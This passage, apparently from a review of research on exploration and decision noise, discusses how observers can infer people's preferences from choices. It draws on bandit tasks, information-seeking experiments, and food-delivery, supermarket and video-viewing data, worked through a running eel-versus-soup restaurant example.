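| Logistic formula, first game only | 88.1 | 76.7 | 11.3 |
| Networks, first game only | 82.8 | 75.3 | 7.5 |
| Networks with access to earlier games | 78.4 | 73.0 | 5.4 |

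Networks given each player's identity predicted choices about 2 percentage points better than the individually fitted formula in both horizons. They also scored higher on McFadden's pseudo-*R*², which is 0 for a model that uses only how often people choose the right-hand machine and 1 for perfect prediction. The formula scored 0.22 and the networks scored between 0.31 and 0.39. The formula therefore misses some structure, but capturing it improved prediction about as much in short games as in long ones, and H6 choices remained 6 points harder to predict.

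H6 choices were already less predictable in the first game, so the difference between horizons can't be entirely explained by people developing different habits for short and long games as they play. In the first game, the difference fell from 11.3 points with the formula to 7.5 with the networks, but only because the networks did worse in both horizons, especially in H1. The drop therefore doesn't support Luo and colleagues' suggestion that the networks found some hidden structure here. With one game per person, the networks had about 1,100 games to learn from, which is very few for a neural network.

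The networks given earlier games made little use of them, and they too were less accurate than the individually fitted formula. They received only the instructed trials from those games, so if someone explored freely in one game, regretted it and played safe in the next, the networks had no record of the choice that caused the change.

Luo and colleagues also report that H6 choices became more predictable as a game went on, although even the sixth choice was less predictable than an H1 choice. Players cannot use what they learn from the last choice, so this is weak evidence that some of the extra noise is unrelated to exploring. It is weak because the network that predicted the later choices did not see the rewards from the player's earlier free choices.

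The paper's title makes a stronger claim than its discussion. In the discussion, Luo and colleagues say that the remaining difference does not by itself establish irreducible randomness, because nobody recorded where people looked, how they moved, or how attentive, aroused or bored they were. An observer who also lacks these records must treat their effects as chance. With more records, some of that apparent chance might become predictable. For example, a restaurant that began recording the weather might find that it could predict some customers' choices that had seemed random.

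### A weaker signal or a hastier decision

Response times offer some evidence of how the extra variability arises. In the drift diffusion model described earlier, evidence accumulates until it reaches a threshold. Let *a* be the height of the threshold and μ the average rate at which evidence builds up in favour of the better-looking option, relative to the noise in that evidence. If the process starts midway between the two thresholds, then

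P(choose the better-looking option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2*a*μ)),

average response time = *T* + (*a*/μ) tanh(*a*μ),

where *T* is the time needed for everything other than deciding, such as pressing the key.

The probability depends only on the product *a*μ, so choices alone can't distinguish a lower threshold from weaker evidence. Suppose *a* and μ are both 1. The chooser picks the better-looking option 88 per cent of the time and takes an average of 0.76 units of time to decide. Halving either one lowers the 88 per cent to 73. But halving the evidence lengthens the average decision to 0.92 units, while halving the threshold shortens it to 0.23.

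Feng and colleagues applied this reasoning to 46 people from two Princeton samples. Participants took about 0.7 seconds on the first free choice, compared with about 0.4 on the preceding instructed trials, which suggests they made their decision then. For most payoff differences, they were slower in H6 than in H1, as the weaker-evidence explanation predicts.

When Feng and colleagues fitted the full model, payoffs influenced the evidence about 65 per cent as much in H6 as in H1, and the threshold was about 93 per cent of its H1 level. The weaker evidence would multiply the noise by 1.55 and the lower threshold by only 1.07. Together they would multiply it by 1.66, whereas the noise estimated from the choices more than doubled. The estimates do not match exactly, but haste, reflected in the lower threshold, seems to be the smaller cause.

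Haste can still affect an observer's estimates for reasons unrelated to the horizon. Phelps and colleagues found that younger adults lowered their thresholds between the first and last of four blocks of games, so a noise level measured early in a session may be too low by the end.

Weaker evidence could mean that payoffs have less influence or that the evidence itself is noisier. Behaviour looks the same in both cases, and the choice equation that Wang and Wilson use shows why. Suppose that payoffs count for only a fraction *k* of their usual weight. The chooser then takes the first option when

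*k*Δ*R* + *A*Δ*I* + *b* + *n*(det) + *n*(ran) > 0.

Dividing by *k*, which is positive, does not change which choices satisfy the condition:

Δ*R* + (*A*/*k*)Δ*I* + *b*/*k* + *n*(det)/*k* + *n*(ran)/*k* > 0.

A smaller *k* therefore looks like an increase in both kinds of noise.

If people simply added randomness in long games, only the random noise, *n*(ran), should grow. If they gave payoffs less weight, deterministic and random noise should grow in the same proportion. In the repeated games, Wang and Wilson found that deterministic noise rose by about 1.4 points on the σ scale and random noise by about 3.9. Relative to their size in short games, these increases were similar, so Wang and Wilson conclude that payoffs probably have less influence in long games.

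This is a reasonable inference, but it depends on the deterministic noise, which their method measures badly. A process that amplified both kinds of noise would produce the same pattern. Feng and colleagues suggest measuring brain activity instead. In long games, the brain's average response to payoffs should be weaker if payoffs have less influence. If the evidence is noisier, the average should stay the same, but individual responses should vary more.

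### How much a noisy choice reveals

If payoffs have less influence when the horizon is long, the visitor's early orders still reflect the same beliefs about soup and eel as their later ones would. The observer only needs to use the right noise level, and usually more choices. When the observer knows σ, the amount of information that one choice gives about the size of a difference is

P(1 − P) / σ²,

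where P is the probability of choosing the better option. The observer needs fewer choices when this quantity is larger.

Given the Tucson noise estimates for equally familiar options (4.40 points in H1 and 7.63 in H6), an observer needs three times as many choices in H6 as in H1 to measure a very small difference between the options equally precisely. For a difference of 8 points, the observer needs 1.9 times as many.

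When the difference is above about 14 points, however, the noisier choices are more informative about its size. Someone who likes one dish 20 points more than another will order it 99 per cent of the time with one choice left and 93 per cent of the time with six. The near-certain choices show which dish the person prefers but hardly distinguish an advantage of 20 points from one of 30, so an observer would need about twice as many of them as of the noisier choices to estimate the difference equally well. Long-horizon choices can therefore be better for finding out how strongly someone prefers an option, even though they are worse for finding out which option they prefer.

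All of this assumes that the noise follows a logistic curve, which is symmetrical. Suppose a customer likes eel 1 point less than soup, and passing influences add 2 points in favour of eel on 60 per cent of evenings and 3 points in favour of soup on the other 40 per cent. These influences average to zero, yet the customer orders eel 60 per cent of the time. An observer who assumed symmetrical noise would wrongly conclude that the customer prefers eel.

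*Time will tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) shows that response times can overcome this problem. If the response times meet a certain condition, choices reveal preferences without any assumption about the shape of the noise. In the example, eel wins by only 1 point on eel evenings, while soup wins by 4 on the others. If people decide faster when one option is far ahead, the customer will order eel slowly and soup quickly, which should make an observer doubt that eel is the favourite. The inferred preference may still include an information bonus, which response times can't separate from liking.

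### Mistakes made while learning

On a rival account, much of the variability arises before the choice, when people learn what the options are worth. Each time they see a payoff, they update their estimate of that option's value, and the update may be inaccurate. On the strongest version of this account, these errors, rather than exploration, explain most choices of an option that seems worse.

Suppose the visitor expects 50 points from eel but gets 70. With a learning rate of one half, the new estimate should be 60. With learning noise, it might be 54 or 66. Choice noise takes a new value every evening, but a mistaken estimate lasts until the visitor eats eel again. If soup is worth 57 points and the visitor estimates eel at 54, they will keep ordering soup, just as they might after an unlucky first taste.

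Lee, Rouault and Wyart (2023), in *Adaptive tuning of human learning and choice variability to unexpected uncertainty*, separated the two sources in a two-armed bandit task with samples of 154 and 142 people. In two conditions, the machines' average payoffs stayed fixed within each round, but individual payoffs varied more in one than in the other. In the third, the volatile condition, the averages drifted. The researchers fitted a Kalman filter to which they added learning noise, which was larger when a payoff was more surprising, and a softmax choice rule with its own noise.

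The model needed noise in both learning and choice to fit people's choices. In the volatile condition, people chose more randomly than in the other conditions but learned more precisely. The two changes were unrelated across individuals (correlation −0.03), and the main results held in the second sample. An observer who models choices with a single noise parameter would therefore combine two quantities that can move in opposite directions.

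Learning noise is also harder to detect than choice noise. People with more choice noise switched machines much more often (correlation 0.71), while people with more learning noise switched slightly less (−0.14). Both kinds of noise went with lower accuracy. So someone who learns badly can look decisive, and an observer may mistake their persistent errors for a stable preference.

This account is compatible with the results of the repeated games. The students had to judge the same payoffs again in each version of a game, so any random error in that judgement would count as random noise. So learning errors could make up much of the 86 per cent that Wang and Wilson classify as random. Neural networks couldn't predict such errors either.

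It is less clear that errors in learning explain the effect of the horizon. The instructed payoffs are equally easy to learn from in short and long games. For learning errors to explain the effect, people would have to process the payoffs less carefully in long games, perhaps because they expect a chance to correct a mistake. Wang and Wilson suggest that people may make more calculation errors in long games even if they have learned the payoffs equally well, because the best first choice is harder to work out with six choices left.

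*Noise in Cognition* (2025) calls errors of this sort computational noise, as distinct from errors in perceiving a cue or giving a response. In one experiment it describes, people had to combine several cues to predict an outcome. A model that added noise after each cue, so that errors built up along the sequence, could explain almost all the departures from ideal judgement. The paper warns that a fixed but faulty method of calculation might produce the same departures. Repeating identical problems helps to separate these explanations, because a faulty method will give the same wrong answer twice.

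An observer needs to know whether people's choices vary despite accurate beliefs or follow inaccurate ones. Suppose eel is 8 points better than soup for every visitor, and visitors order it on 73 per cent of evenings overall. Two explanations are consistent with the same total sales. If payoffs merely have less influence on visitors' choices, each visitor will order eel on about 73 per cent of evenings. If errors in learning are responsible, about 73 per cent of visitors may order eel every time while the rest never do.

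Individual records would separate the two patterns, but they would not show that the soup-only visitors had made a mistake. A laboratory researcher knows what each machine pays, but an observer in the restaurant can't tell from the orders whether a visitor has misjudged the eel or dislikes it. Asking visitors to rate each dish right after they first taste it could help. If a visitor rates the eel well above the soup but then orders soup every night, the observer should suspect that the orders reflect a later belief about the eel rather than how much the visitor enjoyed it.

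## Information people seek when it cannot help them

The most serious objection to treating exploration as a source of error is that people may enjoy finding things out. If a visitor orders eel to learn what it tastes like and enjoys learning it, the order reveals a preference. An observer who subtracts an information bonus then seems to discard part of that preference.

Whether the objection succeeds depends on what the visitor wants. They may order the eel because they expect to enjoy it, because knowing about eel would help them choose better dinners later in the stay, or because they want the knowledge itself and would want it even if they were leaving town the next morning. Since all three motives could lead to the same order, researchers can show that people want knowledge for itself only in situations where it can't improve any later choice.

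### Paying for useless news

*Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (Bennett, Bode and colleagues, 2016) describes a lottery in which participants could see information that could not help them win. In each round, a participant had an even chance of winning 20 cents or nothing, and had to wait 18 seconds for the result. During the wait, five cards turned over one at a time. Participants chose which of two sets of cards to watch. In one set, a majority of black cards meant a win and a majority of red cards meant a loss. In the other, the colours were unrelated to the result. Neither set affected the result, so the informative cards only let participants learn it a few seconds early.

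Watching the informative set cost 0, 1, 3 or 5 cents, charged only after a win. At the highest price, choosing it reduced average winnings from 10 cents a round to 7.5. The 40 people in the first experiment chose it in 44 per cent of rounds. They gave up 2.9 per cent of their available winnings, roughly a quarter of the 11 per cent or so they would have given up by always choosing it. A second experiment with 40 new people had similar results.

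Some of the paid choices may have been slips, but Bennett and colleagues compared two models that both allowed for random choice. A model in which people dislike prolonged uncertainty fitted 37 of the 40 participants better than one in which they cared only about money. It also fitted better overall when the researchers left out the rounds with free information. We can't tell from the choices whether people disliked the uncertainty or enjoyed the information, because both would lead to the same behaviour.

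People differ widely in how much they want information that cannot help them. When *The neural encoding of information prediction errors during non-instrumental information seeking* (2018) repeated the task with 22 people, one chose the informative cards in 15 per cent of rounds and another chose them in every round. In *Real or bogus* (2018), 55 per cent of participants would pay to learn which lottery had determined their earnings. In *When knowledge hurts* (2023), participants accepted a painful stimulus in nearly half of the high-pain trials to learn the result of a coin-flip lottery early.

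People also differ in what they want to know. Kobayashi, Ravaioli and colleagues (2019), in *Diverse motives for human curiosity*, showed 257 people pairs of lotteries. A computer drew a prize from each lottery and paid the sum, but participants could look at only one prize. Suppose one lottery pays 120 to 280 points and the other 250 to 330. Looking at the first prize removes more uncertainty about the total, while looking at the second is likely to reveal a larger number.

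About half the participants (127) favoured both lotteries with a wider range and lotteries with a higher average. Another 43 responded only to the range, and 45 favoured the higher average whatever the range. Only 14 responded to neither. If people sought information only to earn more, they would all have chosen at random, because nothing they saw could affect their earnings.

In a separate task, 90 participants chose which of two lotteries would pay them, and only one revealed its prize immediately. The median participant would give up about 27 points to learn the prize early (*p* = 0.03). Those points were worth only about 5 US cents, but they were about a tenth of a typical prize.

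The interest in large prizes makes preferences harder for an observer to infer, because curiosity is not independent of liking. A visitor may be keener to find out about eel if they expect it to be good. Similarly, participants in *The Value of Non-Instrumental Information in Anxiety* (2025) were more eager to learn an outcome when it was positive or more probable, and less eager when the information cost more.

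Effort or expense may stop people from seeking information without making them less curious. In three preregistered experiments, *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* (2026) varied how much effort it took to get the answer to a question. This made almost no difference to how curious people said they were. A customer who turns down an expensive plate of eel may therefore be as curious about it as one who orders it.

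People may value useless information because information is usually useful. *An energizing role for motivation in information-seeking* (2022) questions the common view that curiosity is independent of people's goals. Bennett and colleagues suggest that a general taste for information may be useful in ordinary life, where the uses of information are hard to calculate. A visitor who follows this habit on the last evening still gets no better dinners from it.

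### Avoiding the unknown

Some people avoid options whose probabilities are unknown, a tendency called ambiguity aversion. In a problem made famous by Daniel Ellsberg, one urn holds 50 red balls and 50 blue ones, and another holds 100 red and blue balls in unknown proportions. A player chooses an urn and wins by drawing a red ball. Many people prefer the first urn, even though someone with no idea which colour is more common in the second has no reason to think it gives a worse chance.

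*Information gaps for risk and ambiguity* links this aversion to curiosity. Betting on the second urn draws the player's attention to a question they can't answer. Players tend to avoid the bet if the question is unpleasant to think about, but may seek it out if the question is pleasant.

The ambiguity can also be partial. *Decision-Making under Ambiguity Is Modulated by Visual Framing* describes a version of the problem in which people see a sample of between zero and 100 balls from the second urn. A [1 3] game resembles this, so someone who consistently avoids the less familiar machine in H1 may be averse to ambiguity, unless they expect unfamiliar machines to pay badly.

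The students tested by Sadeghiyeh and colleagues showed no such avoidance on average, though the people Witte and colleagues tested did.

An average H1 bonus near zero, like the one in the Tucson study, could conceal two opposing influences. Players see what their chosen machine pays even in H1, so a taste for finding out would raise the bonus there, while ambiguity aversion would lower it. We can write the bonus at horizon *h* as

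*A*(*h*) = *c* − *a* + *v*(*h*),

where *c* is what finding out is worth in itself, *a* is the dislike of ambiguity, and *v*(*h*) is the value of the information for later choices, which is zero in H1. Suppose that *c* is 3 points, *a* is 7 and *v*(6) is 9. The player then treats the less familiar machine as 4 points worse than it looks in H1 and 5 points better in H6. In the same way, a visitor might avoid unknown dishes on the last evening and seek them out on the first, with no change in taste.

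Subtracting the H1 bonus from the H6 bonus removes *c* and *a* if neither depends on the horizon. But people may be more curious about a machine they will keep playing, and then the difference includes some curiosity. A researcher could measure *c* without *a* by letting people look at a payoff without changing what they receive, as Kobayashi and colleagues did.

Bennett and colleagues suggest that a taste for information could explain why people often explore more than is optimal, but a constant taste can't explain the excess exploration in the Tucson data. The optimal bonus in the Horizon Task is 0 points in H1 and 3 in H6. If constant attitudes to information and ambiguity accounted for the H1 bonus of −0.73, they would also lower the H6 bonus from the optimal 3 points to about 2.3, but the actual bonus was 5.5. Either people become more curious when they have more choices left, or they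 overestimate how much the information will help them.

### Novelty and blind choices

The pull towards unfamiliar options might not require people to keep track of uncertainty at all. They could simply give a bonus to anything they have never tried. Dubois, Habicht and colleagues (2021), in *Human complex exploration strategies are enriched by noradrenaline-modulated heuristics*, tested this novelty bonus along with another shortcut, value-free random exploration. Someone who uses the latter occasionally ignores everything they know and picks any option with equal probability. With three options, the probability of choosing option *k* is

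P(*k*) = (1 − ε)*p*(*k*) + ε/3,

where *p*(*k*) is its probability under the person's usual rule, and ε is the share of choices the person makes blindly. Ordinary decision noise mostly leads people to options that are nearly as good as the best one, but a blind choice is just as likely to land on a terrible one.

The original Horizon Task is poorly suited to testing either shortcut because it has only two machines and players have already tried both. The 8-point bonus at Princeton therefore can't be a novelty bonus in this strict sense.

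Dubois and colleagues had 60 people pick apples from trees, with larger apples earning more. There were four kinds of tree:

| Tree | Apples shown beforehand | Average size of its apples |
|---|---|---|
| Well known | 3 | Standard |
| Less known | 1 | About the same |
| New | 0 | About the same |
| Poor | 1 | Clearly smaller |

Each round offered three of the four trees, and the player could pick either one apple or six. A novelty bonus should draw people to the new tree, while blind choices should sometimes lead them to pick the poor one. Players also saw every set of trees and sample apples twice, to test whether their choices were inconsistent, as blind choices should be.

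On their first pick, people chose the new tree more often when they had six picks than when they had one (*p* = 0.022). They also chose the poor tree more often, though this difference was only just significant (*p* = 0.049). The model that best predicted their choices combined Thompson sampling with two shortcuts, a novelty bonus and blind choices. In *Dissociating different forms of random exploration*, Dubois, Habicht and colleagues (2019) had compared models by a different method and favoured a version of UCB over Thompson sampling, again with both shortcuts. The task therefore gives better evidence for the shortcuts than for any particular rule people combine with them.

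The blind choices are less clearly exploration. *Value-free random exploration is linked to impulsivity* confirmed in about 580 people that these choices increase with the horizon. More impulsive people made more of them, but the effect of impulsivity was about the same at both horizons, so this effect seems unrelated to the use of information. Dubois and colleagues argue that lapses of attention would not depend on the horizon, but carelessness may also increase with the horizon, as it might in the original Horizon Task.

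Whatever their cause, blind choices can hide a strong dislike. Suppose a customer chooses blindly among three dishes on 15 per cent of evenings and orders soup on the rest. They will then order soup 90 per cent of the time and each of the other dishes 5 per cent. An observer who uses the softmax rule with a noise of 4 points will infer that the customer prefers soup to each of the others by 4 × log(0.90/0.05), or about 12 points, even if the customer finds one of them revolting.

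People can be strongly drawn to a completely new option. In *Learning the value of information and reward over time* (Cogliati Dezza, Yu and colleagues, 2017), people first saw four payoffs from one deck of cards, two from another and none from a third. When the decks were equally good on average, people took the unseen deck on 68 per cent of first free choices. The share fell from 80 per cent when the decks paid poorly to 56 per cent when they paid well, so people also compared the unknown deck with what they already had.

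People chose the deck they had seen twice about as often as the one they had seen four times. A novelty bonus predicts this, while a bonus that shrinks gradually with experience should favour the deck seen twice. However, only about a third of the choices went to either deck, so a small difference could have gone unnoticed. The type of bonus matters to an observer because a novelty bonus disappears after someone tries eel once, whereas a gradual one would still affect the second order.

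### Liking eel and wanting to know about it

These experiments support part of the objection. Many people want information for its own sake, and an assistant that talked a curious visitor out of ordering eel would deprive them of information they value. But the observer is wrong to conclude from the order that the visitor likes eel.

Suppose the visitor expects to like eel 4 points less than soup, but finding out how it tastes is worth 6 points to them. With a noise of 4 points, they order eel 62 per cent of the time. If it tastes exactly as they expected, there is nothing more to find out, and they then order it only 27 per cent of the time. An observer who inferred that the visitor likes eel 2 points more than soup would predict about 12 eel dinners out of the next 20, but the visitor would order about 5.

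The possible motives lead to different choices later. In the last two rows of this table, the visitor expects eel to be slightly worse than soup and chooses without decision noise.

| What the visitor wants | Would they order untried eel on the last evening? | Would they order it again if it tasted as expected? |
|---|---|---|
| To eat eel | Yes | Yes |
| To choose better dinners later | No | No |
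| To know what eel is like | Yes | No |

People can keep wanting information even as their interest in a particular dish fades. Participants in the first experiment by Bennett and colleagues showed no reliable loss of interest in the informative cards over seven blocks of rounds, but each round gave them a new result to wonder about. *Boredom and curiosity* (2024) describes curiosity as a response to specific gaps in a person's knowledge. Boredom instead pushes people away from monotony towards almost anything more informative. A visitor who is tired of soup may order eel because it is different, and may order it again after another week of soup.

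Some options keep providing new information. If a restaurant changes its menu every day, a curious customer may keep coming back, and an observer who infers that the customer likes the restaurant will predict those visits well. The observer could still be wrong about whether the customer would want any particular dish again.

Asking people how curious they are may not solve the problem. According to *Metacognition of curiosity* (2023), people underestimate how strongly useless information will tempt them. Personality questionnaires have given mixed results. Kobayashi and colleagues found that none of their questionnaires predicted which prizes people looked at when those people stood to gain money. But Jach, Cools and colleagues (2024), in *Individual differences in information demand have a low dimensional structure*, found that some curiosity traits predict how much people want information.

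Later orders are a more direct test. After the visitor has tasted the eel, the restaurant could offer it alongside a dish they haven't tried that sounds about as good. A visitor who mainly wants to try new things should choose the new dish, while one who has discovered that they love eel should order it again.

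## Exploration in purchases, meals and viewing records

Companies that infer preferences from millions of choices often have only a record of what people ordered, bought or watched. That record usually omits what each person already knew and how many more choices they had left to make.

### Food-delivery orders

*Context-dependent choice and evaluation in real-world consumer behavior* includes an analysis of orders from the delivery service Deliveroo. The 195,333 customers in the data placed 1,613,968 orders, about eight each, with 30,552 restaurants in 197 cities during February and March 2018. The data also include each restaurant's price, its average rating from one to five stars, and how many ratings it had when the customer ordered.

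The number of ratings gives an observer a rough measure of uncertainty. If individual ratings typically differ from a restaurant's average by one star, the average of four ratings has a standard error of half a star, and the average of 100 has a standard error of a tenth of a star. When two restaurants have the same average, a customer who follows UCB should choose the one with fewer ratings. But many ratings show that many people have eaten there, which a customer may reasonably take as a sign of quality. The two influences could cancel out, so the observer might find no information bonus even if customers had a large one.

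The number of ratings also measures what the public knows about a restaurant, while an exploration bonus depends on what the customer knows. Someone who has ordered ten times from a restaurant with four ratings has little left to learn about it. Past orders would help identify such customers, but two months of data can't show who was already a regular the year before.

Orders from new restaurants are harder still to interpret. These restaurants have few ratings, but they may also offer opening discounts or serve better food than the restaurants they replaced. Older restaurants have survived, so they are probably better than the average restaurant was when it opened. A rush of orders to a new restaurant could come from curiosity, price or quality.

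The observer also has to guess which restaurants each customer considered. The Deliveroo analysis treats all restaurants with the same cuisine in the same city, such as Mexican restaurants in Coventry, as one set of options, and keeps the 821 sets with at least five restaurants. A customer may have looked at only two or three restaurants in a set.

Delivery companies influence what customers see. DoorDash, an American company, uses a bandit algorithm to choose which cuisines to show. Here the company is the learner, using customers' responses to find out what they like. The algorithm shows people the cuisines they seem to prefer and some others they might like. It also uses average preferences in the customer's district and in larger areas, up to the whole world. *Consumers acceptability of using screen capture methods to capture marketing strategies* examined 20 screen recordings of people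 ordering food through delivery apps. For five participants, the food on offer closely matched their past orders.

Suppose two customers like eel equally, and each orders it on 30 per cent of the evenings when the app shows it. The first customer once ordered eel out of curiosity, so the app shows it to them on eight evenings out of ten. It shows eel to the second customer on two evenings out of ten. The first customer therefore orders eel on 24 per cent of evenings and the second on 6 per cent. An observer who sees only the orders and assumes a noise of 4 points will conclude that the first customer likes eel 6.4 points more. The exploratory order led the app to show eel more often, and the later orders then appear to confirm that the first customer likes it more.

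The platform can correct for this if it records what it showed each evening, but it still shows eel mostly to people it predicts will want it. If the algorithm chose some of the dishes at random and stored the probability of showing each one, an analyst could use those occasions for a fairer comparison.

### Long runs in the supermarket

*New model predicts when people are willing to try new things* (2017), a summary from University College London, describes a study of supermarket purchases by Peter Riefer, Bradley Love and their colleagues. They analysed anonymous records from over 280,000 shoppers who regularly bought beer, bread, coffee, toilet paper, washing detergent or yogurt. *Shoppers like what they know* (Todd, 2017) reports that the data cover almost five years. The longer shoppers had been buying the same product, the less likely they were to try another. Once they did try something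 new, the same pattern began again.

An uncertainty bonus seems to predict the opposite. Suppose a shopper's beliefs about two coffees both start with a standard deviation of 10 points, and each cup indicates quality with noise of the same size. The standard deviation for the first coffee falls to 7.1 points after one purchase and 3.2 after nine, while the other stays at 10. If the bonus is half a point per point of uncertainty, it favors the untried coffee by 1.5 points after one purchase and 3.4 after nine. This advantage would grow faster if the untried coffee might also have changed in the meantime. In experiments with monetary rewards, people became more likely to try an uncertain option the longer they had stayed with a known one.

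Love's explanation is that when rewards are subjective, choices shape preferences. In his example, "someone who drives a BMW becomes a BMW person". To test their model, Riefer and colleagues sent coupons to thousands of shoppers. Those who had recently switched brands were twice as likely to use a coupon to try a new product.

But the switching rate could also fall during a run without any change in people's tastes. If half of shoppers switch on 10 per cent of purchases and the other half on 50 per cent, the average switching rate starts at 30 per cent. After five repeat purchases, nearly everyone still in a run is from the first group, and the average is 12 per cent. The same thing can happen within one person's record, because people have longer runs with products they like.

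Learning could also produce the pattern, even with an uncertainty bonus. Suppose the shopper initially thought the two coffees were equally good, but the first is really 10 points better than they expected. If their experience matches the coffee's true quality, their estimate of its advantage rises from 5 points after one purchase to 9 after nine. Subtracting the untried coffee's bonus leaves a lead of 3.5 points after one purchase and 5.6 after nine. The shopper becomes less likely to switch because they have learned that they like the first coffee, and the growing bonus is too small to offset this.

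The coupon result fits all of these explanations. People who have just switched may be habitual switchers, or may not yet know whether they like their new brand. So in the supermarket data, an uncertainty bonus alone can't predict when shoppers will try something new, but it may still be one of several influences.

Separate evidence suggests that choosing something can make people like it more. *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* (Hornsby and Love, 2020) describes an earlier experiment in which people pressed a key to choose between holiday destinations without seeing which was which. They were then told which destination they had chosen, and their later ratings favoured it. Prior liking can't explain this, because the choice was effectively random. In one of Hornsby and Love's own experiments, people chose between two political candidates on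 trivial grounds, such as whether the candidates liked cats or dogs. When their chosen candidate later revealed a political view, they were more likely to agree with it, whether it was left-wing or right-wing.

Hornsby and Love also built a model of how this might work. It represents each product as a point described by its attributes, such as the hops and branding of a beer, and each person's preference as an ideal point in the same space. People tend to choose products close to their ideal point. Each choice then moves the ideal point towards the chosen product and increases attention to the attributes that distinguish it from the rejected one. A simulated chooser that started with no preference between two types of product strongly preferred one after 10,000 choices, because it had happened to pick that type more often at the start.

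When ordering a dish makes a person like it more, their later choices are harder to interpret as evidence of their earlier tastes. If the visitor expects to like eel 4 points less than soup, but each order of eel raises their liking for it by 1 point, four orders will close the gap. An observer who then infers that the visitor likes the two equally will be right about their current tastes, but that liking doesn't explain why they first ordered eel. An assistant that wrongly took the first order as a sign that the visitor liked eel, and kept suggesting it, could help create that preference.

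The supermarket study also found that shoppers who tried more new beers tended to try more new detergents, and that individual rates of exploration were stable over many years. Exploration looks more consistent here than across bandit tasks, where Witte and colleagues found weak agreement. But a shopper's rate of trying new products, like a switching rate in a bandit task, can't substitute for an estimate of the information bonus. A household that follows discounts, or shops for several people with different tastes, will try more products in every category without being especially curious.

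### Estimating tastes while allowing for trial purchases

Economists have long known that people may buy a product for the first time to test it. Erdem and Keane (1996), in *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, built this into a model of brand choice. Consumers in the model are unsure what each brand is like. They get noisy signals about a product from using it and from seeing it advertised, and they update their expectations by Bayes' rule.

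Erdem and Keane compare two versions. In one, consumers buy the brand with the highest expected utility today. In the other, they look ahead and maximize expected utility over a planning period, so a brand can be worth buying for what it will teach them. In a simplified form, a forward-looking shopper gives each brand a score of

expected quality − (price sensitivity × price) + trial value + random influences,

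and buys the brand with the highest score. In the first version, the trial value is zero.

The trial value has the same role as the information bonus *A*, but it follows from what the shopper believes, how informative each use is, and how much the shopper cares about later purchases, so a researcher doesn't estimate it separately. Suppose someone expects a new detergent to be 4 points worse than their usual brand at the same price, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and one wash would reveal its quality exactly. They can switch if it turns out to be better, and this option is worth an average of 2.3 points for each later purchase, counting the cases where they don't switch as zero. The expected loss from the trial is 4 points, so it is worthwhile for someone who will buy detergent at least twice more.

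In practice, using a product once rarely reveals everything about it, so the calculation has to allow for many possible sequences of experience. Erdem and Keane approximate it by simulation and interpolation. They also have to use simulation to estimate the model, because this involves averaging over quantities missing from the data. For example, a purchase record shows that a family bought a detergent, but not how well it cleaned their clothes.

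To separate taste from trial value, a researcher can start with experienced buyers. Someone who has used both detergents many times has little left to learn, so their choices at different prices mainly reflect how much they like each one. Newcomers' choices reflect expected quality plus trial value. Suppose experienced buyers act as though the new detergent is 4 points worse, but newcomers act as though it is 2 points better. The 6-point difference may be the value newcomers place on the trial, or they may have expected the detergent to be 6 points better than it is.

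Purchase frequency could help separate these explanations, as the number of dinners left could for the visitor. If trial value matters, a large family that buys detergent every week should be more willing to try a new brand than someone who buys it twice a year. The comparison is imperfect because large families may also want different things from a detergent.

An advertisement might leave a shopper's expectation of the new detergent unchanged but make them more certain of it, reducing the standard deviation from 10 points to 8.9. The value of the option to switch would then fall from 2.3 points per later purchase to 1.9, so a forward-looking shopper should be slightly less inclined to try the brand. A shopper who dislikes uncertainty might be more inclined to buy it. Purchase data would show only the net effect, much as an average bonus near zero in the Horizon Task could result from curiosity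 and ambiguity aversion offsetting each other.

Without this kind of variation, a researcher has to rely on assumptions, such as that shoppers' initial expectations are correct on average. Comparing how well the two models fit does not solve the problem, because a higher expected quality can offset a lower trial value without changing the predicted sales, just as liking could offset the information bonus in the eel example.

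Ching, Erdem and Keane (2013), in *Learning Models*, use this framework to organize two decades of research on consumers who learn about products. Shoppers who think manufacturers keep changing their recipes have reason to keep testing other brands. An observer whose model assumes that quality is fixed would tend to attribute this continued switching to noise or weak preferences.

### Measuring curiosity from viewing history

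Video platforms have longer records of each person's choices than most shops do. *When Does a Recommendation Spark Curiosity?* (Li and Tuzhilin, 2026) uses viewing history to estimate how curious a person would be about a video they haven't seen. The method is based on the theory that curiosity arises when people notice a gap between what they know and what they want to know. A gap that is too small is uninteresting, but people who know nothing about a subject may not notice the gap.

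The measure combines three quantities. The information gap, *g*, is the distance between the video and a summary of the person's viewing history. The surrounding context, *f*, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the person has watched that resembles the video. The reference gap, *r*, is an average of the gaps in the videos they have watched, with more weight on recent ones. Curiosity is then

*C* = *f* × exp(−(*g* − *r*(1 − *f*))² / 2*w*²),

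where *w* sets how quickly curiosity falls away from its peak. If *r* is 4 and *f* is 0.5, curiosity peaks at 0.5 when the gap is 2. If the person has watched more similar videos and *f* is 0.8, the peak rises to 0.8 and moves to a smaller gap of 0.8. When *f* is zero, there is no curiosity at any gap.

This differs from UCB, which gives the largest bonus to the option a person knows least about. The formula also assumes that curiosity doesn't depend on how useful or pleasant the missing information would be, but in some of the lottery experiments described earlier, people were keener to learn about good outcomes.

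Li and Tuzhilin compared the measure with answers from 283 people, who each saw 15 film recommendations and rated their curiosity on a seven-point scale. The measure correlated with these ratings at 0.636 when the researchers used the gap sizes they had designed into the choice of films, and at 0.598 when they computed the gaps from data, as a platform would have to. Three existing measures, based on unexpectedness, a taste for variety and an ideal level of surprise, reached 0.603, 0.589 and 0.611. The new measure therefore led all three with the designed gaps but not with the computed ones, although a different way of representing the films raised its computed score to 0.621.

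Other results support the shape of the formula. People were hardly curious about films unrelated to anything they knew (an average of 1.41 out of 7) or about a film chosen to be as similar as possible to one they already loved (1.48). In between, curiosity rose and then fell as the gap grew. Curiosity peaked at a gap of 2.80 when people had little related knowledge and 1.87 when they had more, as the formula predicts.

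The measure may not separate curiosity from liking. Someone who has watched many crime films knows a lot about them but probably also enjoys them, and both would raise *f*. Li and Tuzhilin also train their model so that the distance *g* predicts which videos people click on, so existing tastes affect the gap itself. In the survey, they asked how novel and unexpected each film seemed and how much people already knew about it, but not how much they expected to enjoy it. A participant who reported being very curious about a film may simply have wanted to watch it.

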